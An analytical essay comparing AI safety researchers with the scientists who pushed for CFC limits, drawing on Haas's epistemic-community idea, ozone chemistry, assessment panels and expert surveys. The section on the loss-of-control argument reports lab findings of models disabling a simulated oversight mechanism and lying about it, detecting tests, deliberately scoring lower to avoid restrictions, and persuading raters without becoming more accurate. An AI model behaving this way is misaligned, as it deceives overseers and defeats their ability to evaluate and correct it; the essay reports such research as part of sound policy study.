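# How AI safety researchers differ from the ozone scientists as advisers to governments

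## The two groups of experts and the idea behind the comparison

An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Political scientists use the idea to explain how governments agree on technical questions that few politicians understand. One of their main cases is the effort to protect the ozone layer. From 1974 to about 1990, a network of atmospheric scientists and allied officials pressed for limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Governments limited CFCs and later agreed to ban them, even though the gases were useful and profitable and nobody could see the damage.

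AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm and how to prevent it. Like the ozone scientists, they warn governments about a hazard that most officials cannot assess themselves. Whether they can have a comparable effect depends on what gave the ozone network its influence and how much of that AI safety researchers have.

### The ozone case

The research behind the warning began in 1973, when the chemist F. Sherwood Rowland proposed to the US Atomic Energy Commission, a long-standing sponsor, that his group study what happens to CFCs in the air. Mario Molina joined the group that year. Rowland recalled in The Scientist's *Atmospheric Chemistry* that the two soon deduced the gases would last 50 to 150 years on average before decomposing. In June 1974 they warned in the journal *Nature* that CFCs carry chlorine into the stratosphere, where it destroys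 the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

Scientists spent the next decade testing the claim. They documented the build-up of the gases, found proof that CFCs break down in the stratosphere and deplete ozone there, and quantified the adverse effects, according to *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the science and the policy. In May 1985 Joseph Farman of the British Antarctic Survey and two colleagues reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica, the "ozone hole". In September 1987, 24 nations and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limited CFCs. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals.

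### Haas's explanation

The political scientist Peter Haas set out to explain why governments listen to some experts. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. The members can come from several disciplines, but they have four things in common:

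1. Principled beliefs, meaning values that give them a reason to act on the problem at all.
2. Causal beliefs about which practices produce the problem, from which they work out what a given policy would achieve.
3. Notions of validity, meaning criteria they have settled among themselves for weighing evidence and accepting a claim as knowledge.
4. A common policy enterprise, meaning practices directed at a set of problems, presumably out of a conviction that human welfare will improve as a result.

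The combination matters more than any single item. Members of a profession such as economics share methods and a body of knowledge but not a cause, and campaigners can share a cause without agreeing on how the harm comes about. Haas distinguished experts of this kind from an interest group by arguing that the experts would withdraw from the policy debate if they met findings that undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on.

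Haas called the three steps in his causal account uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. The account starts with a government that does not know what to do, because success depends on other states' choices and nobody can fully estimate the consequences of acting. Its officials have little use for raw data and need someone to explain how the process in question works, how it connects with other processes, and what would probably follow from each course of action. Often they realise this only when a crisis disrupts their routine, and a striking scientific finding can be that crisis.

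Experts then supply the interpretation, and in doing so they can go beyond answering questions. By explaining causes and effects, they show a government who stands to lose and who stands to gain, and the government may revise its view of its own interests. Ministers who had thought of CFCs as a chemical industry issue could come to see that they also affected skin cancer rates. Experts can also narrow the choice of policies by pointing out which would not work.

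Such influence can last because of the third step, in which experts win posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international secretariats. They bring their beliefs into the daily work of those bodies and do not have to persuade every new minister from scratch. One government can then influence others, so a view that took hold in a few offices spreads to other countries.

Haas thought experts' influence had limits. When the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, politicians have tended to settle the matter on political grounds. Some leaders ask for advice only to justify what they already want, and can blame the advisers if the policy goes wrong. The distribution of power among states also limits how much any network of experts can influence them. The account applies whether or not the experts are right, because Haas wanted to explain their political influence,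 and said plainly that a consensus is not necessarily the truth. One therefore does not need to decide whether AI safety researchers' fears are sound before asking whether the researchers are likely to influence governments.

### Who belonged to the ozone network

Haas applied the idea to ozone in a companion article, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), which describes a network of atmospheric scientists and "concerned policymakers". *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a teaching chart from UCLouvain in Belgium, lists the network's members according to Haas. They include Rowland and Molina of the University of California, Irvine, Michael McElroy of Harvard, Paul Crutzen of the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry in Germany, Robert Watson of NASA, and Farman. The chart also lists Mostafa Tolba, who ran the United Nations Environment Programme, Lee Thomas, who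 ran the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Everyone on the chart worked for a university, a research institute or a public body, and none worked for a company that made CFCs.

Haas drew on more than thirty-five interviews, held between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, and on files from the UN programme and the State Department. He concluded that the network's members had affected both the timing and the strictness of the controls, partly by persuading individuals and partly by taking over channels through which governments made decisions. He thought their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, mattered most because what those two did changed the situation for every other government and firm.

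The interviews are good evidence about who talked to whom, but weaker evidence about what decided the outcome. They took place after the treaty, when everyone knew the result. Maxwell (1997), writing on the phase-out in a business journal, complained that the participants had oversimplified its causes, and rival explanations give more weight to commercial interests.

### Who counts as an AI safety researcher

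Nobody has drawn up an equally tidy list for AI safety, and it is not always clear who belongs to the group. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defined the field broadly, as research that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They expected many researchers to accept that definition if asked, but found that people in the field often speak and act as though the field were narrower. Researchers and activists who work under the separate label "AI ethics" also study the harms AI does to society. Ahmed and co-authors note in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that observers often cast the two groups as opponents.

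Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared the group to a lump of Play-Doh. It has no procedure for joining. People are members because they share a worry about AI, which ranges from the end of humanity to the worsening of existing social and political problems. Frazier counted law professors and some of the people who build AI systems as members.

That last point contrasts with the ozone chart. A notice for a talk at CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes members spread across the tech industry, academia and policy organisations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 people from 13 countries, has a similar mix of contributors. Some work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are frontier AI companies (developers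 of the most capable general-purpose models). Others come from Alibaba and Huawei, from the UK's AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office, from universities such as Oxford and Tsinghua, and from non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety. Not all of them do research, and all took part as individuals. Still, it would be hard to find a similar list that left out the companies.

AI safety researchers study more varied harms than the loss of ozone. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts these harms into three kinds. People may use AI maliciously, for instance to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, AI systems may malfunction, and widespread use may do damage that no single failure explains, such as disrupting the labour market.

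Loss of control is one of the malfunctions, and it is the harm that most distinguishes AI safety from ordinary product safety. It occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them, or could do so only through extreme effort or sacrifice. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, for example with access to cloud computing or permission to run its own code.

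The tendency can arise without anyone's malice. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, even though that goal fitted its training perfectly. The mistake was harmless in this case, but AI safety researchers worry about a far more capable system that has a similar fault and can also deceive its overseers or resist being shut down.

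Researchers look for such faults, and for dangerous abilities, with evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. A test of ability might give the model programming tasks of increasing length and record the longest one it can reliably finish. A test of behaviour gives the model a chance to misbehave. In one that Bengio and colleagues describe, the evaluators give the model a list of unrealistic tasks and see whether it falsely marks them as complete.

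### How AI safety researchers fare against the four criteria

AI safety researchers fit the idea of an epistemic community most easily in their shared values. Ahmed and co-authors, who study AI safety as such a community, describe its members as translating shared moral claims into technical work and policy recommendations.

Causal beliefs are harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues found that their contributors largely agreed on the core findings, including that present methods of managing the risks are insufficient. But experts differ widely on loss of control, which some consider implausible. How far they share causal beliefs depends largely on whether they disagree about how the harm would come about or only about how likely it is.

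Evaluations are the nearest thing the field has to a common test of validity, but Casper and Mindermann call evaluation an immature field in which laboratory results translate poorly to the real world. This also makes Haas's withdrawal test awkward to apply. Atmospheric scientists could say fairly clearly which measurements would count against their claims, but it is less obvious what result would oblige someone worried about loss of control to leave the debate.

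There is little evidence that AI safety researchers share a policy enterprise, at least in the documents that most experts have put their names to. Casper and Mindermann state that their consensus covers research priorities and is not a policy document, and Bengio and colleagues recommend no particular policies. Haas's wording is loose enough that a common research agenda may partly meet the criterion. But the ozone network sought limits on CFCs, which a legislature could write into law.

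Haas's definition includes recognition, which came late to AI safety researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on the existential risks of AI as "very fringe". By 2026 more than 30 countries and international organisations had nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, so governments, at least, no longer treat the subject as fringe.

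Experts who meet all four criteria for an epistemic community might still not gain influence over policy. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis on the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, Kalish (2025) concluded that the AI safety community had acquired many of the attributes of an epistemic community but had failed to gain lasting influence over policy in either country. Kalish blamed competition between the great powers. The thesis stops in 2024 and covers only two countries, though they are the two that matter most.

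### Which differences count

A difference between the two groups weakens the analogy only if AI safety researchers lack a feature that helped produce the ozone network's influence. CFCs are gases and AI models are software, for example, but we can't infer from that alone whether ministers will listen. We can use Haas's three steps to check whether a feature mattered by asking at which step, if any, it contributed to the network's influence.

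The two groups differ in academic background, but this does not seriously weaken the comparison. The ozone network drew its authority from atmospheric science, while AI safety has computer scientists alongside philosophers and lawyers. Haas held that an epistemic community need not consist of natural scientists, as long as society values its members' knowledge, and the same journal issue treats economists and arms control specialists as comparable cases. Agreement among the ozone experts mattered at the second step, because a government that hears two contradictory interpretations can pick the convenient one. If AI safety researchers lack that agreement, the analogy is weaker.

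A feature missing from the AI case can have a substitute. For example, a run of serious accidents might alarm governments as effectively as the hole in the ozone layer did. The comparison also depends on a correct explanation of why governments acted on ozone. Haas advised comparing countries where a community of experts was active with countries where it was not, and asking what would otherwise have happened, but ozone is still a single case with a single treaty. If governments acted mainly because of commercial interests, then some features that look decisive on Haas's account were merely present at the time.

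Five features of the ozone network have a clear place in the sequence, and AI safety researchers differ, or may differ, on each of them. Because the ozone scientists agreed on the cause of the harm, governments had one interpretation to consider when they might have had several. The scientists could measure the hazard, so they could test their claims, and measurements in 1985 shocked governments. Independence from the regulated industry can affect whether officials trust an interpretation, although researchers inside AI companies may know things that outsiders cannot. Holding positions in government is Haas's third step. Cohesion, the ability to hold a common position despite disagreements, kept the choice from reverting to politics.

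All five concern the experts, but the sequence also requires a government that is still unsure where its interests lie. That may not be true of a government that has already decided it must win a race to build advanced AI.

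## Agreement about what causes the harm

Experts can agree on how a harm comes about and still disagree about how large it will be or what to do about it. The ozone scientists had settled the basic chemistry by the early 1980s, but their estimates of the damage kept changing, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had shown what was causing the hole over Antarctica. These scientists were less united than people tend to remember, so AI safety researchers need less agreement to match them, though they may still fall short.

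### The chlorine cycle

Once CFCs reach the stratosphere, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom can then go through two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen and chlorine monoxide. The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom to form another molecule of ordinary oxygen. This releases the chlorine atom, which can destroy another ozone molecule. If we add the two reactions together, the chlorine cancels out, leaving O₃ + O → 2 O₂.

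A catalyst drives a reaction without being used up, and its chain length is the number of times it repeats the reaction cycle. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, published by the US National Research Council in 1982, Cicerone used a chain length of 10,000 to show why even a small amount of chlorine matters. With a chain that long, a gas at one part per billion can control another at ten parts per million.

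Other reactions interrupt the chain. For instance, chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate, which keeps the chlorine from destroying ozone for a time. To calculate the total loss of ozone, scientists had to know how often such interruptions happen at each height and temperature, and how winds move the gases around. For about a decade, they were sure of the cycle but unsure how much damage it did.

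### Estimates of the damage

Rowland and Molina at first predicted an ozone loss of 7 to 13 percent over a century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). The official American estimates then varied widely. Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) reported that a National Research Council panel had put the eventual loss at 16.5 percent, more than double the 7.5 percent in the council's 1976 report. A British government report from the same period held that scientists understood ozone depletion too poorly for such figures to mean much. By 1981 the calculated loss was back down to perhaps 6 percent, and Cicerone warned that further oscillation would not be surprising.

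According to Reason, the National Academy of Sciences concluded in 1984 that total ozone might increase. Reason is a libertarian magazine and the article was sceptical of the ozone campaign, so the magazine had a motive to emphasise how much the estimates changed. But the conclusion is less odd given that Cicerone had already described how chlorine could destroy ozone in the upper stratosphere while extra ozone formed below about 25 kilometres, leaving the total almost unchanged.

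Most of the swings in predicted ozone loss came from new laboratory measurements. Between 1979 and 1981, chemists found that several reactions ran faster than they had thought, including one between nitric acid and hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water. With the new rates, the models showed less hydroxyl and less chlorine monoxide below 30 kilometres, and so predicted less ozone loss. Haas notes in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* that at least 192 chemical reactions and 48 light-driven processes take place in the stratosphere, and that most models included about 150 of them or fewer. The results also depended on future CFC emissions. The projected harm to health was 90 percent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 percent a year than if they grew by 1.2 percent.

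None of this changed the belief that chlorine from CFCs attacks ozone. Cicerone wrote that field measurements had confirmed every element of the original hypothesis, and that "no serious doubt at all" existed about a strong effect at a height of 40 kilometres. He was one of six consultants whose papers were appended to the National Research Council's *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction* (1982), which warned that such papers did not necessarily express the views of the Council's committees. But his position is a fair example of how an ozone scientist at the time could be confident about the mechanism while openly doubting the number.

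A government that wanted to delay could still use the doubt to justify it. In 1980 American and British ministers could each have cited an official scientific report from their own country, and the two reports supported different conclusions. Haas expected politicians in this situation to choose the convenient interpretation.

### Three explanations of the ozone hole

Scientists had expected the clearest ozone losses at around 40 kilometres, but the hole that Farman and his colleagues reported in 1985 did not fit that expectation. The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that NASA and four other bodies set up in October 1986, found that the Antarctic losses reached 95 percent between 15 and 20 kilometres. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so the two-step cycle could not have caused these losses alone.

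Farman's group suspected chlorine from the start, and other chemists worked out how it might act. Thin clouds form in the extreme cold of the polar winter. On the surface of the cloud particles, long-lived, harmless chlorine compounds could turn into reactive ones, which would start destroying ozone when the sun returned in spring.

Some scientists had a rival theory, that the sun was the cause. They thought the peak in solar activity around 1980 had produced extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which had sunk over the pole and destroyed ozone in a catalytic cycle of their own. A burst of solar protons in August 1972 had already reduced ozone at high latitudes for several weeks, and Cicerone cites studies that traced that loss to nitrogen oxides.

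Other scientists thought the ozone had merely moved. They believed the winds had changed, so that air poor in ozone was rising over Antarctica from the lower atmosphere. If they were right, CFCs had not caused the hole.

The dispute could be settled because each theory implied something different about the air inside the hole. The solar theory required plenty of nitrogen oxides. The wind theory required rising air, rich in gases from near the ground. If chlorine was responsible, there should be a lot of reactive chlorine and very little reactive nitrogen, because the cloud reactions that free reactive chlorine also remove reactive nitrogen.

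In August 1987 more than 100 scientists travelled to the far south to find out what was destroying the ozone over Antarctica. Physics Today's *Ozone Depletion at the Poles* (1988) describes how they sampled the stratosphere from high-flying aircraft and studied it with balloons and remote sensing from the ground. They found little reactive nitrogen, which was evidence against the theory that solar activity caused the loss. They also found that air had sunk instead of rising, which was evidence against the theory that winds caused it. Reactive chlorine was 50 to 100 times its normal level. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Stratospheric Ozone* (1989) concluded that the chlorine and bromine observed could explain 60 to 100 percent of the rapid loss that followed the return of sunlight that September.

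The supporters of the wind theory were right that weather matters. The cold, isolated mass of air over the winter pole allows the clouds to form, and the hole was much shallower in 1988 than in 1987. The chemists also had to revise their account. Solomon (1999) wrote that the hole radically altered the earlier picture, which was based on reactions between gases, by revealing the role of surfaces. The consensus of the early 1980s had therefore identified the right chemicals but missed the process that did the most dramatic damage.

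### What scientists knew when governments signed

Delegates signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before the expedition had reported. According to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline of the ozone dispute, the expedition ended in October and found that chlorine was to blame, and a conference confirmed the finding in November. That September, the journal *Nature* published an article by its editor, John Maddox, titled "The Great Ozone Controversy".

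Negotiators could rely on the chlorine cycle, the steady build-up of CFCs and the existence of the hole, but they could not say what caused the hole. Nor had anyone yet found a statistically significant decline in ozone over the rest of the world. The World Meteorological Organization credits the Trends Panel with the first analysis to show one, which the panel did not announce until March 1988.

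Negotiators had found one way to deal with the uncertainty about numbers. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* cites the record of a 1987 meeting at which scientists compared different models' results for various strategies of CFC control. Models that predict different total losses can still all predict that one policy will leave more ozone than another, which may be nearly all a negotiator needs to know.

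How far scientists agreed on the cause, even by 1988, is disputed. In *Ozone and climate governance*, a critique of the idea that science drove the treaty, Grundmann (2018) argues that the Ozone Trends Panel agreed that ozone was declining globally but not on the causes. The panel's own text supports only the first claim, because it says the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica.

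The evidence supports Grundmann better elsewhere. The panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent from 1969 to 1986, but said only that the changes "may be due wholly, or in part" to trace gases, mainly CFCs. It was cautious partly because the winter losses were larger than the models predicted. Grundmann's summary also slightly overstates how well the decline itself was established, because the panel considered the ground-based records inadequate for the tropics and most of the Southern Hemisphere.

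Scientists agreed on the cause slowly, region by region, and some of the most important parts of that agreement came after the treaty. In 1989 the World Meteorological Organization assessment stated that no known natural process could account for the northern winter ozone losses, but it also reported "major gaps" in the models, which did not properly simulate the chemistry of the polar clouds.

The remedy left much less to argue about. If chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone, the answer is to release less CFC, and Grundmann observes that governments only ever had two options, to wait or to regulate. They still had to decide how far and how fast to cut. The expedition made a difference here, because McElroy told the US Senate in October 1987 that further cuts were needed immediately, and a year later the head of the Environmental Protection Agency called for a total ban. The 1990 ban set 2000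 as the deadline for ending CFC production, according to a later WMO chronology.

### The argument for loss of control

For some of the harms that AI safety researchers study, the cause is hardly in dispute. Nobody doubts that a criminal can use an AI model to write malicious code. Loss of control is the harder case, and it is also the one on which the most drastic proposals depend. The argument for it has five links:

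1. Developers build AI systems that are capable enough to undermine human control.
2. Some of these systems acquire aims that nobody intended.
3. The systems are in a position to act on those aims.
4. People fail to notice the problem, or notice it and cannot correct it.
5. The result is catastrophic, and not just expensive or embarrassing.

Researchers can already test parts of this. The *International AI Safety Report* reported that the length of task an AI agent can carry out on its own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which bears on how soon capable systems will arrive. Unintended aims have turned up in small ways, as with the agent that learned to go to a place rather than to collect a coin. In another experiment, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems got better at convincing those people that the answers were correct, although their accuracy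 did not improve.

Some evidence also bears on whether systems would act against their overseers. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. Because of that instruction, the experiment is better evidence of what models can do than of what they would tend to do. Correction could be difficult because models have learned to recognise when someone is testing them, and in some experiments they scored lower on tests of ability after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. Training against such behaviour reduces it, but can also make models better at avoiding detection.

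The evidence has become more worrying. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Five months later, the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice and an early warning of more serious problems.

No experiment directly tests the last step, from a system escaping correction to its doing catastrophic damage. Whether that would happen depends on the system's goals, what it had access to and how people responded, and for now we can only reason about these.

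The ozone argument also depended on a series of steps. CFCs had to reach the stratosphere intact, light had to break them up, the chlorine had to destroy ozone, and the extra ultraviolet light had to harm people. But scientists could check each step separately while the damage was still small. AI safety researchers can check the early steps of their argument on weaker systems. They then have to assume that the results carry over to stronger ones, and a sceptic can reject that assumption while accepting every experiment so far.

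### From five links to one number

If each of the five links in the argument has a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability of the whole chain is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. At 0.5 for each link, it is about 0.03. Two researchers can accept the same argument, differ by only 0.3 on each link, and still differ about tenfold on the conclusion. So a wide spread of estimates does not in itself show that experts disagree about the mechanism.

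Multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to harm can also mislead. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and people find it hard to think that way. If AI systems have acquired unintended aims and are acting on them, then alignment has turned out to be difficult, and correction is more likely to fail than it seems today. Someone who judges each step from the present will tend to set the later probabilities too low.

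Suppose a forecaster thinks AI systems are equally likely to be hard to control, with each of the five links to catastrophe having a probability of 0.95, or easy to control, with each at 0.3. Multiplying the links gives a chance of catastrophe of 0.77 in the hard case and 0.002 in the easy one, for an average of about 0.39. If the forecaster instead averages the link probabilities first, to get 0.625, and then multiplies, the result is about 0.10, which understates the risk implied by the same beliefs by about three quarters.

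Splitting almost any argument into more steps can also shrink the result, since ten steps at 0.8 each multiply to only 0.11. A single chain leaves out other routes to the same outcome. These objections don't show that the true probability is high, and someone who assigns 0.8 to each of five steps because each seems plausible hasn't measured anything either.

Researchers call an overall estimate of this kind p(doom), for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides it into four components and lists published guesses that range from 0 percent for the AI scientist Yann LeCun to almost 100 percent for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50 percent. It gives the components values that fit these totals, which illustrates the guesses but does not test them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard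 method for arriving at such a number. People also mean different things by doom, which can cover human extinction, humanity's permanent loss of power or the collapse of civilisation.

The ozone estimates seem more orderly in comparison. They ranged from about 6 to 16.5 percent for most of the period, and a chemist could usually say which reaction rate had caused a revision. No laboratory result would require LeCun and Yudkowsky to bring their estimates closer together by a known amount.

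### Where AI experts disagree

Surveys can help show whether experts differ only over the final risk estimate or over the causal links behind it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers.

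On the general question there was broad agreement. Some 77 percent thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent also thought that people generally overstate those risks, and when Field asked about particular steps in the argument, opinion divided:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Existing methods of machine learning can produce AI better at science than the best humans | 27% |
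| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

These disagreements are about how AI would cause harm. Someone who believes that AI systems will have no goals of their own rejects the claim that they will acquire unintended aims, and someone who believes we can always turn them off rejects the claim that we would be unable to correct them. The answers also fell into two groups, which Field describes as a camp that sees AI as a controllable tool and a camp that sees it as an uncontrollable agent.

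The AI safety researchers in the sample differed most from their colleagues on whether people can correct AI systems. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), they averaged 1.29 on the claim that we can always turn AI systems off, against 2.93 for academics. The gap was small on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, at 3.71 against 3.35. This is weak evidence, because the group consisted of about ten people and most had attended the same fellowship. Still, it suggests that AI safety researchers are united more by a conviction that people will struggle to stop AI systems than by a theory of how those systems go wrong.

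Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew such concepts tended to worry more. Field may be right, but the cause could run the other way, since people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it. Respondents also read a short passage during the survey, in most cases a warning about the risks of technology, and it had no clear effect on their opinions. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of the scepticism, the passage might have had a larger effect, although a single excerpt is a weak test.

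A response rate of 10 percent could easily bias the results, but a much larger survey also found experts divided. The research group AI Impacts surveyed thousands of authors, and Field reports that roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. Both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026, and expert opinion can change quickly when AI capabilities change.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the fullest case against the argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to change the economy over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it. They doubt that greater intelligence automatically gives a system power over the world. They also think familiar safeguards, such as audits, fail-safes and limits on a system's permissions, can keep people in charge. Elsewhere they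 have argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

Bengio and colleagues show that AI spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did, which gives reason to question Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that asking a chatbot for advice is very different from letting it run a power grid. The dispute over safeguards is about whether an AI system would actively try to get round them, and the laboratory evidence on that is recent and hard to interpret.

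This dissent differs from what ozone scientists faced in the early 1980s, when most informed doubt was about how much ozone would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that the steps in the causal chain follow from one another. Both are insiders, since Kapoor helped write the *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan was one of its senior advisers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the disagreement over loss of control comes from disagreement about all three of its conditions (ability, tendency and opportunity), so it concerns most of the argument.

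Such a chain also doesn't point to a single remedy. A government that wanted to break it could stop developers from building the most capable systems, pay for research into training, restrict what AI agents have access to, or improve monitoring. Each measure acts on a different link, and people who accept the whole argument can reasonably prefer different measures. Field asked when humanity should build AI that surpasses the best human scientists, and found little consensus within or between the professional groups. The ozone scientists were luckier, because cutting CFCs worked against every step of their chain at once.

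### Bodies that speak for the experts

Scientists usually have to work deliberately to reach agreement. In the 1970s and early 1980s, national bodies issued their own ozone reports. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme then began sponsoring joint international assessments, and the first major one appeared in 1985. For the Trends Panel, more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data, whereas earlier reviews had mostly summarised published papers.

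The 1989 assessment shows how scientists advised governments under the Protocol, which required governments to review its controls in the light of new science. About 70 scientists met in The Hague in October 1988, and roughly half worked on the scope of the scientific report. Authors wrote it between January and June 1989, with contributors and reviewers from 25 countries, and in July 43 scientists reviewed the draft over five days in Switzerland. According to the World Meteorological Organization, the officials who would consider amendments were due to receive the findings by the end of August.

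In the later assessments, according to the *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol*, reviewers first comment by post, and then a panel meets for a week to agree on the conclusions of each chapter and complete the summary. The meeting is the important step because the scientists there settle on the wording, so a minister who wants a different answer has to look for it elsewhere.

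The *International AI Safety Report* looks similar, with more than 100 contributors and a panel of nominated advisers. But its writers take account of reviewers' comments where they think it appropriate, and the chair has final responsibility. Nobody has to agree to the text, which, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. The report is a careful account of the evidence, including the evidence that experts disagree.

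In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), who also helped to write the 2026 report, distinguishes forming a consensus from producing or summarising evidence, and argues that no established body forms a consensus for AI policy. Bommasani recommends the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a model. Its authors meet repeatedly and seek agreement through argument, without a vote. Where they cannot agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to ranges of probability. Bommasani would like NeurIPS to try something similar, but concedes that the conference depends heavily on money from the AI industry.

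The Singapore Consensus better deserves its name, because participants from rival companies and countries agreed on a common list of research priorities. These range from tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested to better preparation for failures. One is to define clear red lines for systems that could undermine human control. The equivalent for ozone scientists in 1987 would have been agreeing to study how much chlorine was too much.

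A third body may come closer to the ozone pattern. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members are to summarise the evidence every year. It has the formal standing that the other two lack. Bommasani wrote that year that its function was still unclear and its future uncertain after remarks by President Trump at the United Nations. Unlike the ozone panels, it has no treaty to inform. The scientists who met in Switzerland in 1989 knew which decision their report would inform and roughly when governments would make it.

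Better procedures can bring out agreement only where the evidence supports it, and the research itself may need stricter practices. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles for the field, with a scoring system that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. Navaie argues that average test scores are poor evidence of safety, because to claim safety is to claim that something will not happen, even under pressure from a system that may be hiding its faults. The code would require researchers to report worst cases, disclose their methods as far as security allows, and let others verify the results.

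In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten papers on AI safety against five markers of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations openly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the coding, and with such a small sample the true share of verified papers could be as high as 28 percent. Even that would be low for a field whose findings governments may have to act on. The Trends Panel, by contrast, would not accept the existing ozone records until its own members had worked through them again.

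## Measuring the hazard

The ozone records that the Trends Panel reworked, some of them decades long, measured the very thing people were worried about. Governments need a measure like that to judge how serious a hazard is and, later, whether their rules are working. A good measure tracks the harm itself, or something close to it, and responds to changes in policy. Its users know roughly how wrong it can be, and outsiders can repeat it and get the same answer. No single ozone measure did all of this, but the scientists had several that made up for one another's weaknesses. AI safety researchers have plenty of numbers too, but none of them measures the chance of a catastrophe.

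### Ozone in Dobson units

Dobson units are named after Gordon Dobson, the Oxford physicist who built the standard instrument for measuring ozone in the 1920s. One unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. The ozone above a typical spot measures about 300 units, so under those conditions it would form a layer about three millimetres thick.

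The instrument relies on the fact that ozone absorbs some ultraviolet wavelengths much more strongly than others. An observer points it at the sun and compares the light at two wavelengths. The more ozone there is overhead, the weaker the strongly absorbed one is beside the other. Leaving aside corrections for scattering by air and dust, the thickness of ozone is

X = [ln(I₀₁/I₀₂) − ln(I₁/I₂)] / [μ(α₁ − α₂)]

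where I₁ and I₂ are the intensities at the ground, I₀₁ and I₀₂ are the intensities above the atmosphere, α₁ and α₂ express how strongly ozone absorbs each wavelength, and μ is the length of the sunlight's slanting path relative to a vertical one. The observer reads the intensities at the ground, laboratory work supplies the absorption, and the height of the sun gives the path. Nobody has to forecast anything.

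People feared skin cancer more than ozone loss itself. But less ozone lets through more ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer, and physicists can calculate how much more. The thickness of the ozone column is therefore a fairly direct indicator of the harm.

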